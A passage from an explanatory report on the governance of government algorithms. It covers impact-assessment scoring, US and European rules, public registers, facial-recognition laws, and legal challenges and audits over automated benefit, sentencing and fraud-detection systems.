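The department then answers the mitigation questions, which cover matters such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy. The scoring rule is:

- if the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum, the final score equals the raw score
- if it is 80% or more, the final score is the raw score minus 15%.

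The department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to reach the 80% threshold (61.6). If it gets 64, its score of 90 is reduced by 15% to 76.5. That is 45% of 169, so the system drops to Level II (26% to 50%), or "moderate impact". If it gets 61, nothing is deducted and the system stays at Level III. Going from 61 to 62 points can therefore change the level, even though going from 20 to 60 has no effect.

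The deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is a little above a boundary. A system moves from Level III to Level II, for example, only if its raw score is between 51% and about 58%. A system with a raw score of 65% stays at Level III however good its safeguards are.

The next table shows what the department would gain from the lower level, based on the requirements before the June 2025 amendments. Those amendments strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

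| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and courses |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | The deputy head, the department's top official |

At both levels, the department must notify the public and have an outside expert review the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that only Level I systems can go without a review.

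The most important difference is that a person must make the final decision at Level III. The officers in the example already decide every case, so their work would stay the same at first. But a Level III result in the updated assessment would prevent the department from later letting the model reject claims on its own, which a Level II result would allow.

### What the scoring rewards

The weights produce some odd results. Data can contribute up to 55 points and impact only 52, so a system's information sources count slightly more than its effects on people. A system with the maximum for both decision and impact, but no points in any other area, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which puts it at Level II. Such a system is unlikely to exist, since one that serious would probably score points in other areas too. But it would need about 67 of the remaining 109 points to reach Level IV.

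The official instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it isn't cautious for risk questions, because a department that doesn't know whether its model could harm disabled people gets a lower risk score than one that knows it could.

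Two requirements limit these problems. Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they should know more. They must also publish the final results so that other people can dispute the answers.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports a low raw score of 30 for a machine-learning system that changes how employment insurance staff handle their workload by giving priority to active claims. The score put the system at Level I, so the department didn't need to arrange a peer review or give special notice. The order of the work can matter a great deal to a claimant whose payment is late, though these lighter requirements may be reasonable for a system that changes that order. The score comes from an earlier questionnaire than the version with 51 risk questions that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat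 used in 2024, so raw scores from different years are not directly comparable.

### From environmental reviews to algorithms

The idea of an algorithmic impact assessment comes largely from environmental law. Under a 1969 American statute, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project, such as a dam, consider alternatives and publish their findings before they go ahead. The statute doesn't forbid harmful projects. AI100 cites two works on applying this approach to algorithms, including Selbst's article *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, which proposed that police forces publish an impact statement before they adopt predictive technology.

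Canada's version also had a political purpose. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the 2018 paper that proposed it, cites a poll in which only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI in implementing policies such as who can immigrate, and only 30% accepted algorithms for deciding who gets support such as employment insurance. The paper argues that the technology had moved ahead of public acceptance and that an assessment would help close the gap. An assessment could do this without preventing harm, by reassuring the public about a system that doesn't work.

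Metcalf, Moss and colleagues make the main criticism in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), AI100's other reference. They point out that people have to agree on what counts as an impact and how to measure it. If the agency makes these choices alone, it will tend to count what it can easily measure, and the result may differ greatly from the harm that people experience. A benefits office might record how many correct claims the model flags and how long the checks take, but probably not how many people gave up a valid claim because they feared an investigation.

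Self-assessment makes this worse, because the official who fills in the questionnaire often runs the project and wants it to go ahead. *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act* (2021), from Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argues that accountability depends on who does the assessment, what forum they must answer to, what triggers the assessment, which projects are exempt, and how far the public can take part and read the result. A related report, *Assembling accountability*, compares algorithmic assessments with practice in other fields, including finance and the environment.

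By these standards, the EU's rights assessment has a clear trigger and a forum, the market surveillance authority. But the Act doesn't require the agency to consult the people affected. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants the Commission to consult widely on the questionnaire and publish fuller guidance with it. It argues that early advice from rights bodies could also make the process cheaper.

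Defenders of self-assessment can reply that nobody knows a system better than the agency that plans to use it. An outside assessor would have to rely on the agency for most of the facts. Answering the questions may also help a project team notice a problem while it can still change the design. And if the agency publishes its answers, outsiders can check them. The World Privacy Forum interviewed a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how the immigration agency's algorithms affect decisions about his clients. It also found that the assessment's designers had revised its criteria and scoring several times.

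The lawyer's example is a good argument for publication, but it doesn't show that the assessments are accurate or that departments changed their systems because of them. Finding that out would require comparing systems before and after assessment, or having two independent teams assess the same system to see whether they assign it the same level. If two honest teams scored the benefits model at 80 and 95 points, one would put it on Level II and the other on Level III before any deduction for mitigation.

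### The American memoranda

In the United States, the Advancing American AI Act and related orders require federal agencies to report how they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets the conditions for using it. OMB issued its first government-wide memorandum on these conditions, M-24-10, in 2024 under President Biden. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the memorandum included risk assessments, transparency, safeguards and a process for waivers.

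The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with M-25-21, which OMB called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum encourages agencies to use more AI, but it keeps a set of minimum practices for "high-impact AI", including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these in place. If a high-impact system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

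The minimum practices have two large exceptions. Small, time-limited pilots don't have to follow them in full, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report information about these waivers alongside their inventories.

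A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers procurement. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts should also protect the agency from becoming dependent on one vendor and give the agency what it needs to carry out the minimum practices. These terms address several of the complaints Johnson and colleagues heard from city employees. But they apply to federal contracts, and a small city has much less power to insist on them.

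### What federal agencies have done

FedScoop, which covers government technology, reports that about 40 agencies appear in the 2025 inventories and that most listed more uses than the year before. Most of the listed uses were still in preparation or in pilots. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks the increase probably reflects better reporting, new uses, and a jump at NASA.

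Agencies differed widely in how many high-impact uses they disclosed. Some of this variation is natural, since a benefits agency makes more decisions about people than a space agency does. But the agencies' compliance plans also showed that some used more complex processes than others to decide what counted as high-impact.

Few agencies have reported waivers, and FedScoop found that most don't mention them. One of the few in use is the Department of Energy's waiver of independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the review requirement apparently didn't apply to it.

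The small number of waivers could mean that agencies are complying, or that they have classified few systems as high-impact. Suppose an agency has 100 AI uses and 20 of them affect people's rights. If it labels only 5 as high-impact, the other 15 need neither the safeguards nor a waiver, and the inventory will still show full compliance. An auditor should therefore start by sampling the uses that the agency did not label high-impact.

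The rules also have gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. GAO (2026) concluded that the guidance did not fully address eight of them.

### Idaho and Connecticut

State laws can apply to the courts and benefit offices that the federal memoranda don't cover. In 2019, Idaho passed a law on the tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial. The law lets the public inspect the documents and data behind these tools, and lets defendants see how their own scores were calculated. Developers can't withhold this information by claiming it is a trade secret. Defence lawyers and researchers can use it to test a tool, but the law doesn't require the tool to be accurate or fair.

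Connecticut's 2023 law applies to state agencies more broadly. They must publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems, including whether each one makes or supports decisions and whether it had an impact assessment before use. The state must also keep assessing the systems to make sure they don't cause unlawful discrimination. Connecticut residents can therefore learn about a benefits model from an official list, while residents of many other states have to rely on a journalist or a records request.

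### Missing entries in public registers

Britain has a similar list for central government. Departments fill in a standard record for each tool, stating what it does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people are involved in the decision. The government made this a requirement for all departments in February 2024. By January 2025, 33 records had appeared, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. That is low for a government of that size, although nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a complete list of tools, which does not exist.

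The requirement is government policy, not a statute, so a department that publishes nothing breaks no law. Departments can also withhold details to protect security or prevent fraud. This exemption will probably matter most for systems such as the one the DWP uses to select Universal Credit claims for review, where outsiders have the strongest reasons to want to know the error rates.

The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, relies on public bodies to list their own algorithms. Readers can learn from such a register that a system exists, but not whether it works, as Amsterdam's disputed claim in its Smart Check entry shows.

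In Canada, the gap is harder to measure because outsiders don't know how many systems should have a published assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* set a goal of increasing and verifying departments' compliance, and proposed a signed report, which would at least make a named official responsible for a false or missing answer.

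With all these registers, the easiest breach to commit, leaving a system off, is also the hardest to detect. An inspector could compare the register with a second source, such as payments to software vendors. If a department has paid for 12 scoring tools and the register lists 7, the inspector can ask about the other 5. This method would miss free tools and models that staff built themselves.

### Facial recognition as a test of stricter rules

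Governments have tried a wider range of rules on facial recognition than on most predictive systems, although it doesn't predict what people will do. It identifies them by comparing a face in an image with stored photographs. In 2021, AI100 found approaches that included limits based on accuracy or on the agency involved, rules about training and procurement, moratoria, and outright bans. It suggested that this variety might foreshadow how governments would treat other kinds of AI.

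**Bans.** San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and other cities followed. But a city's ban doesn't bind neighbouring police forces, and the Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked such forces to run searches for them.

New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 to let police use it when investigating violent crimes. In 2025, the Post reported that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the relaxed rules did not allow this.

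Virginia largely stopped its local police from using facial recognition in 2021. A year later, it replaced this restriction with a law that permits the technology for listed purposes if the product is at least 98% accurate in federal tests. A product with a high test score can still produce many false matches when police search a large database. If they search for one suspect among 1 million photographs, and the software wrongly matches 1 photograph in 100,000, they will get about 10 false matches.

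Washington State requires agencies to announce that they intend to use facial recognition, publish an accountability report and hold public meetings before they use it. A suitably trained person must review the results before they lead to a serious decision. Police generally need a warrant to track someone with facial recognition.

A moratorium gives officials time to study a technology, but they need someone to do the research and must make a decision at the end. California barred facial recognition in police body cameras from 2020 through 2022, and the ban lapsed because legislators didn't renew it. New York State suspended the technology in schools in 2020 while officials studied it, and made the ban permanent in 2023.

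The EU's AI Act combines several of these approaches. It bans police from using AI to identify people in public spaces in real time, with exceptions such as the search for a kidnapped child, which normally need prior authorisation from a judge or independent authority. It classes searches of recorded images as high-risk uses, which it allows under conditions.

Despite these cases, several early bans remain in force, and even a ban that police sometimes evade may reduce use considerably. If a city's police would have run 1,000 searches a year but instead asked neighbouring forces to run 10, the ban prevented most of those searches. But the reversals in New Orleans and Virginia show that legislators may abandon a ban when they want to look tough on crime, and the evasions show that a ban has to cover searches that others run on the agency's behalf.

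### Choosing how strict to be

A ban makes the most sense when the harm is severe and no test before use could show that the system is safe. Predicting crime from someone's profile fits this description fairly well, because the records reflect where police patrol and a person can't disprove a prediction about the future. A ban also doesn't depend on the agency's opinion of its own system. But it prevents good uses along with bad ones. If Colorado had banned predictive tools in child protection in 2019, nobody would have learned that one of them might reduce injuries.

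Conditions let an agency keep a system that proves useful, and a government can make them stricter for riskier uses. A system that ranks claims for a quick check needs fewer safeguards than one used to decide whether to detain a defendant. But conditions require people to enforce them. A regulator with three employees can't carefully examine 400 impact assessments a year, so it may check only that each one is complete. Governments can reduce this problem by demanding evidence that is easy to verify, such as error rates on local cases, instead of long statements of intent.

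Disclosure is the least burdensome requirement and doesn't stop any system from being used, so there is little reason to limit it to high-risk systems. The immigration lawyer could use Canada's assessments only because departments had published them. But people applying for food assistance or sitting in jail rarely read government registers. They depend on lawyers, journalists and researchers to do so, and those people can't examine a system that isn't listed. An agency could prevent such omissions with little effort by adopting a rule that its finance office won't pay for a scoring tool, and its IT office won't connect one to a database, until the tool is in the register.

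## Notice, appeal, audits and court challenges

A public register can tell a lawyer that an agency scores benefit claims, but it doesn't help a mother whose payment stopped this morning. Suppose a wage-matching program credits her with the earnings of another woman of the same name, and the office ends her food assistance. To get it back, she needs:

- a letter telling her that an automated match contributed to the decision, because otherwise she may assume that a caseworker read her file
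- reasons specific to her case, such as "our records show $1,900 in wages from a warehouse in March", to which she can reply that she has never worked there
- a way to correct the record at its source, or next month's match will repeat the mistake
- a reviewer who can change the result and doesn't just confirm that the program ran properly
- continued payment until somebody has decided, since winning in June doesn't buy food in April.

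If any of these is missing, the others lose much of their value. For example, a reviewer with full powers can do little for someone who doesn't know what to dispute.

### A hearing before the money stops

The leading American case on continuing payments until a hearing is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City could end a family's welfare after an internal review and seven days' notice. The family could object in writing, but got a hearing in person only after the payments had stopped. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional right to due process, because people who depend on welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait. The city had to hold the hearing before stopping payments, let recipients speak and question adverse witnesses, and have an impartial official decide and give reasons.

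Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court limited the principle by allowing the government to stop disability payments before a hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the government's costs, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a wrong decision. Under this test, the case for a prior hearing is much stronger if 30 of every 100 automated terminations are wrong and a hearing would catch 25 of them than if only 2 are wrong. But claimants can seldom make this argument, because few agencies publish their error rates.

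On June 18, 2026, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, upheld a provision allowing agencies to suspend benefits as a precaution when they have serious doubts about fraud. According to Public Sénat's *Le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi*, it added that a suspension must not compromise essential healthcare. The provision's effect will depend largely on what counts as a serious doubt. If an office treated a model's flag as a serious doubt, and the model were as precise as the one in the opening section, three out of four suspensions would affect households with correct claims.

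### Three failures in which people had to disprove a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated benefit debts by averaging income and involved no prediction. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the program spread each total evenly over the July-to-June tax year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and lived on benefits from January to June. Averaging would make it appear that they had earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 for which they had truthfully reported no income. The program would then calculate a debt for those 13 fortnights.

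People had to disprove these debts with payslips that were sometimes years old. In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. From 2017, a tribunal also ruled against individual debts. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case.

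Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, an automated system that applied fixed rules, and wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. A mismatch between a claimant's and an employer's figures could trigger a questionnaire, and anyone who failed to answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding without a human reviewing the case. The agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment and interest, so a $1,000 mismatch could become a bill of more than $5,000. The state stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm that victims could sue the state for damages until 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*.

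In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning predictive model to choose some applications for manual checks. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and called this discriminatory. But parents' financial ruin came mostly from a legal rule that officials and courts applied to those under investigation. Under that rule, if a parent received €10,000 in childcare benefit and should have paid €1,000 towards the care, but could prove payment of only €900, the authority could demand that the parent repay the whole €10,000.

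In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families whose payments it had stopped in 2014. The country's highest administrative court still accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. An early estimate was that 26,000 parents were affected, and the state has since recognised about 40,000.

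| | Used prediction? | What people had to prove | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, a fixed formula | Their income in each fortnight, years later | Over four years from the start to the end of averaging |
| MiDAS | No, fixed rules | That a mismatch was not fraud, within ten days | About two years to end automatic findings, nearly nine to win the right to damages |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, to select some of the cases | That they had paid their full share of the costs | Five years from the stopped payments to the change in the courts' rule |

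Better predictions would not have helped the victims of Robodebt in Australia or MiDAS in Michigan. In the Netherlands, a fairer model would have spread the investigations differently, but parents who made small errors would still have faced enormous bills. In all three countries, the agency could demand money on weak evidence and leave the person to find better evidence, so the agency suffered little from its own mistakes. Requiring it to obtain payslips or fortnightly wage records before claiming a debt would have shifted the burden of proof to the agency.

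### A secret formula in a Wisconsin sentence

A person may know that a court used a score and still be unable to examine it. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and he received six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS treated the scoring formula as a trade secret, so he could not find out how the formula weighed his answers.

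In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge's use of a risk score with a secret formula at sentencing did not violate the defendant's right to due process. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the facts behind the score, since most came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that every report containing one must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that it rests on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority defendants.

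Checking the facts in his file protects a defendant from only one kind of mistake. He can have an arrest removed if it belongs to his brother, but if the formula gives far too much weight to his age at first arrest, the score can be wrong even when every fact is right. Wisconsin's written warnings don't help the judge either, because they don't indicate how large the error might be. *The Automated State* (2024) reports critics' broader charge that opaque and often proprietary systems can't meet basic demands for reasons. Idaho's law against trade-secret claims for pretrial tools addresses the problem more directly than the warnings do.

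### Why being picked for a check is hard to challenge

Most legal protections apply to a decision, such as a sentence or the end of a benefit. Being selected for investigation usually counts as a preparatory step, and the person may never learn of it. If investigators find an error, they cite the evidence that proved it, such as a payslip, in their decision. An appeal is then about the payslip, not the score that led them to ask for it.

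If investigators find nothing wrong with a flagged claim, the household has no decision to appeal. In the opening section's example, the model flagged 650 households, and 490 of them had correct claims. Those 490 households are the best evidence of how often the selection goes wrong, but they have nothing to bring before a court.

A check can harm the person being checked even if it finds nothing wrong. In France, it may involve a home visit, questions to neighbours and a suspension of payments, according to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*. Selection by people can be just as hard to challenge as selection by an algorithm. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2026) says that French police have the family benefits offices check several thousand people a year and don't have to justify their suspicions. In November 2026, the group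 announced a legal challenge to the agreements and legislation that allow this.

The clearest court ruling on selecting people for investigation concerns SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many public bodies to find people at risk of committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. A high risk led to a "risk report", and an agency decided whether to investigate. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how it worked, and the law did not require anyone to tell people about a report on them. The court considered a risk report a significant interference with private life even though it was not yet a decision about a benefit.

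The state didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. But the court accepted that governments may use new technology against fraud. It rejected this law because its safeguards were too weak, and it did not decide whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under EU data protection law. A law with stronger safeguards for a similar system might survive a court challenge.

### What two credit-scoring cases changed

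The EU Court of Justice came closer to answering that open question in two disputes about private companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly. In the first dispute, a German bank had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave that person a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

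In December 2023, the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency that had calculated it wouldn't have to explain it.

A public agency could face a legal challenge over its use of a model's score even if a person signs off every case. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 checks and officials carry out 990. A claimant could argue that the officials draw strongly on the score, and that the score is therefore the decision. That argument is much weaker if officials drop 400 of the checks after reading the files. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, has written a report on what human involvement amounts to when the state calls a decision only "partially" automated.

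After the SCHUFA ruling, the GDPR still allows automated scoring with a significant impact if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Génération-NT therefore goes too far in writing that the ruling prohibits all such scoring. A claimant challenging selection for a check also has to show that being selected affects people about as seriously as being refused a loan.

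The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), defines the explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in plain terms, which personal data had been used in the assessment and how. Handing over a formula doesn't meet this requirement, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result may, for example "without the two unpaid bills from 2023, you would have passed".

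The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This would have given Loomis more than the Wisconsin court did, because someone independent would at least have examined the formula. But the GDPR right applies to automated decisions, and a separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts.

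### The French family benefits case

A pending French case concerns how the Cnaf, the fund that pays France's family benefits, chooses which households to check. The fund bases the choice on scores that estimate each household's risk of a large overpayment. According to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), the model analyses data on more than 32 million people every month. In October 2024, 15 organisations went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to challenge the fund's implicit refusal to end the scoring. Ten more joined them in January 2026. Amnesty International (2024) has an English version of the application.

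The organisations rely on data protection law and the ban on discrimination. In their reply brief, published on the website of the social workers' association ANAS, they also argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. The Défenseur des droits gave them some support in an unpublished opinion that journalists have read, finding that the tool appears to cause excessive checks on the poorest people and that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established".

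The fund's main answer is that a person decides whether to open each check. According to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles*, the fund also says that the model accounted for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024, which could still be nearly 315,000. The percentage is hard to interpret unless the fund separates quick comparisons of records from home visits. If scores led to half of all home visits, the 1% figure would greatly understate the model's importance.

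The two sides disagree most clearly about low-income benefits. In the model the fund has used since January 2026, receiving the minimum income benefit (RSA) or the top-up for low-paid workers still raises a household's score, according to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*. The fund explains that these benefits depend on income that people declare every quarter, which leaves more room for mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the law on indirect discrimination also requires the burden on poor households to be proportionate. A reminder or a corrected form might prevent many of these errors without an investigation.

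The fund began using a new version of the model in January 2026, while the case was under way, but the challenge concerns a refusal from September 2024, when the fund used a model from 2018. In a February 2026 filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) said it had asked for the 2018 version on January 28 and had not yet received an answer. An agency can replace a model before a court rules on it, so courts need a way to make agencies preserve old versions.

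Solidaires (2026), a trade union federation, published the coalition's call for the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. That court's ruling would apply across Europe and could settle whether choosing someone for a check can count as an automated decision when an official decides the outcome. The coalition expected a public hearing in spring 2026.

### WISeR and its contractors

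Decisions in Medicare's WISeR programme are more urgent, because patients may be waiting in pain for the result. Since January 2026, doctors in six American states have had to request advance approval for 13 kinds of treatment to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private contractors use AI to assess the requests. The pilot runs through 2031, according to Healthcare Dive. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

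The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked CMS for records on January 29. It sued in March after getting no answer, according to Courthouse News' *Digital advocacy org sues Medicare for access to AI model records*. EFF has since published about 1,000 pages that CMS released because of the lawsuit. CMS says contractors should answer coverage requests within 72 hours, but one took 83 days, and patients have no denial to appeal while they wait. In the first three months, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

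These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, since some of the treatments may have had little value. Some approvals were wrong too. A month before the launch, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready.

The payment rules are a stronger reason for concern. Contractors earn money on the requests they refuse, unless the patient wins an appeal. EFF says they can receive up to 20% of the associated savings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At that rate, refusing a $5,000 procedure could earn a contractor $1,000. A poor quality score cuts payments by only 5 to 10%, so the contractor would still get at least $900.

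Appeals can correct this incentive only if patients use them. Suppose a contractor wrongly refuses 3,000 requests, and 300 patients appeal and win. It loses its payment for those 300 but keeps it for the other 2,700. CMS could reduce the problem by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, using the results to estimate how many refusals were wrong in total, and charging the contractor for that number.

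EFF had also asked for any tests of the software for accuracy or bias. Important questions remain open after the release, including whether the AI systems predict anything or only compare requests with written criteria. So the lawsuit has revealed more about how CMS manages and pays its contractors than about why the software gives a particular request a favourable or unfavourable result.

### When a change of software works like a new rule

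American agencies must usually announce a binding rule in advance and let the public comment on it. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that a change in mandatory software can have the same effect as a binding rule without notice or public comment. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, removed the option to recommend "release" from the tool it uses to assess detainees. One study estimated that the change halved releases. If ICE had instead issued a written order never to recommend release, lawyers would have had a text to challenge.

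Talbert also describes eCAT, a program that disability examiners must use. It leads them through a fixed series of screens and produces the official explanation of their decision. The Social Security Administration once changed the program so that examiners could no longer base a decision on a particular medical-vocational rule by mistake. The change may well have prevented errors. But if software blocks a line of reasoning that the law allows, that reasoning will also be missing from the explanation, and a judge will have no reason to ask about it.

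He proposes treating software as a possible rule if three conditions hold:

1. Officials must use it in decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
2. Its design limits lawful lines of reasoning across many cases.
3. Its output becomes part of the record that courts review.

An agency could reply that the law exempts internal procedures, including a program that puts questions in order, and that months of consultation would delay urgent corrections. Talbert accepts that minor changes to screens and thresholds need no consultation if they don't materially affect outcomes. Raising a cut-off from 0.30 to 0.31 is maintenance, but lowering it to 0.15 could send thousands more families into an investigation, even though the change to the code is almost the same. For the harder cases in between, an agency could rerun last year's cases with the new setting and consult the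 public if more than, say, 5% of the results change.

In 2018, an Arkansas state court struck down a rule that replaced nurses' judgment about home-care hours with an algorithm, because the state's public notice had not made the change clear. The court did not rule on the algorithm's quality, so the state remained free to try again with a proper notice.

### What auditors can see

Courts examine a system only when someone sues, but a national audit office can examine systems that nobody has complained about, because the law gives it access to documents and staff. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy and security. Three met all the requirements and six did not. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where crimes would occur.

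The court's 2024 review was broader but less detailed. The court asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, only about 5% of which appeared in the public algorithm register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems. Nine audits can't show how often government algorithms fail, and the count relied on what the organisations reported. But together, the audits and the review suggest that registers alone are a poor guide to which algorithms the state uses.

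Outsiders usually get much less access, and the kind of access determines what they can find out.

| Access | What an outsider can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and internal reports | Who earns what, and how long people wait | EFF and WISeR |
| Code with its weights | How the score of an imaginary household changes with its circumstances | Earlier Cnaf models |
| The model and its training data | Whether it gives some groups higher scores | Lighthouse Reports in Rotterdam |
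| Results of the checks, including random ones | How often flags are right, and what the model misses | An agency's own tests, or an auditor with legal powers |

In Viva Magazine's interview *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, Bastien Le Querrec, a lawyer for La Quadrature du Net, says the group simulated households with old versions of the Cnaf's scoring code and found that scores rose as signs of hardship accumulated. Such a simulation shows how the model scores a combination of facts, but not how many real households have that combination or how often checks on them found an overpayment. The Cnaf has published the code of its new model but not the training data, so outsiders still can't work out either figure.

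In its financial audit of the family benefits branch for 2025, France's Cour des comptes reported that the branch had detected €509 million in fraud, less than 10% of the estimated total, according to Boursorama's *Erreurs, fraudes... Après trois ans de refus, la Cour des comptes certifie*. Home and other on-site checks, which the auditors consider the most effective kind, had fallen by 46% between 2019 and 2024 and by another 9% in 2025. These figures show how much fraud the branch misses and suggest that it may need inspectors more than a better risk score, but they don't show whether it selects people fairly.

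Audits have sometimes led to compensation. After outside researchers examined the Dutch student finance agency's risk profile, the government set aside €61 million in 2024 to compensate more than 10,000 students. In France, it is less clear whether scrutiny led to change. Critics had attacked the use of disability benefit receipt as a risk factor, and the new Cnaf model doesn't include it, but the fund says it dropped the factor because it was too weakly linked to actual overpayments.

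### How much an agency can keep secret

Agencies have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. If people knew that a fraud model ignored claims below €500, some would claim €490. The Cnaf relied on this argument when it refused to release its code. In December 2022, the French commission on access to public documents said that the Cnaf could withhold the current version but had to release old ones. The Cnaf then handed over versions from 2011 and 2014, with some criteria blacked out because the current model still used them.

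In January 2026, the fund published its new model, including the variables and their weights, while the model was in use. This weakens the claim that such models work only if they are kept secret, although it will take time to see whether anyone exploits the information. The risk in France is also lower than it once was, because since March 2025 the fund has filled in income declarations for the RSA and the low-wage top-up automatically. Claimants therefore have fewer chances to enter a false figure.

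Disclosing some of the facts a model uses does more harm than disclosing others. A parent can't easily change the number of children in the household to get a lower score, and misstating the rent is useless if the office compares it with the lease. The facts worth keeping secret are those that people can easily misstate and that nobody verifies, and a model probably shouldn't rely on those anyway. Random checks also help, because even someone who knows the whole formula can't be sure of avoiding one.

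An agency can more easily justify keeping an exact cut-off secret than withholding its reasons for a particular check. But if hundreds of claimants compare the reasons they were given, they might reconstruct much of the formula. An agency that fears this could show the full model to a court or regulator in private, as the EU Court of Justice requires for trade secrets, and give claimants only the main facts in their own case. The judge would still need expert help to understand the model, and claimants would have to trust an examination they could not see.

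The agency could also limit the conflict by delaying notice until the check is over, because telling a suspect about an investigation in advance can ruin it. It could then write to everyone it checked, including the 490 households with correct claims, and tell them that a model selected them, which facts counted most, and how to correct any that were wrong.
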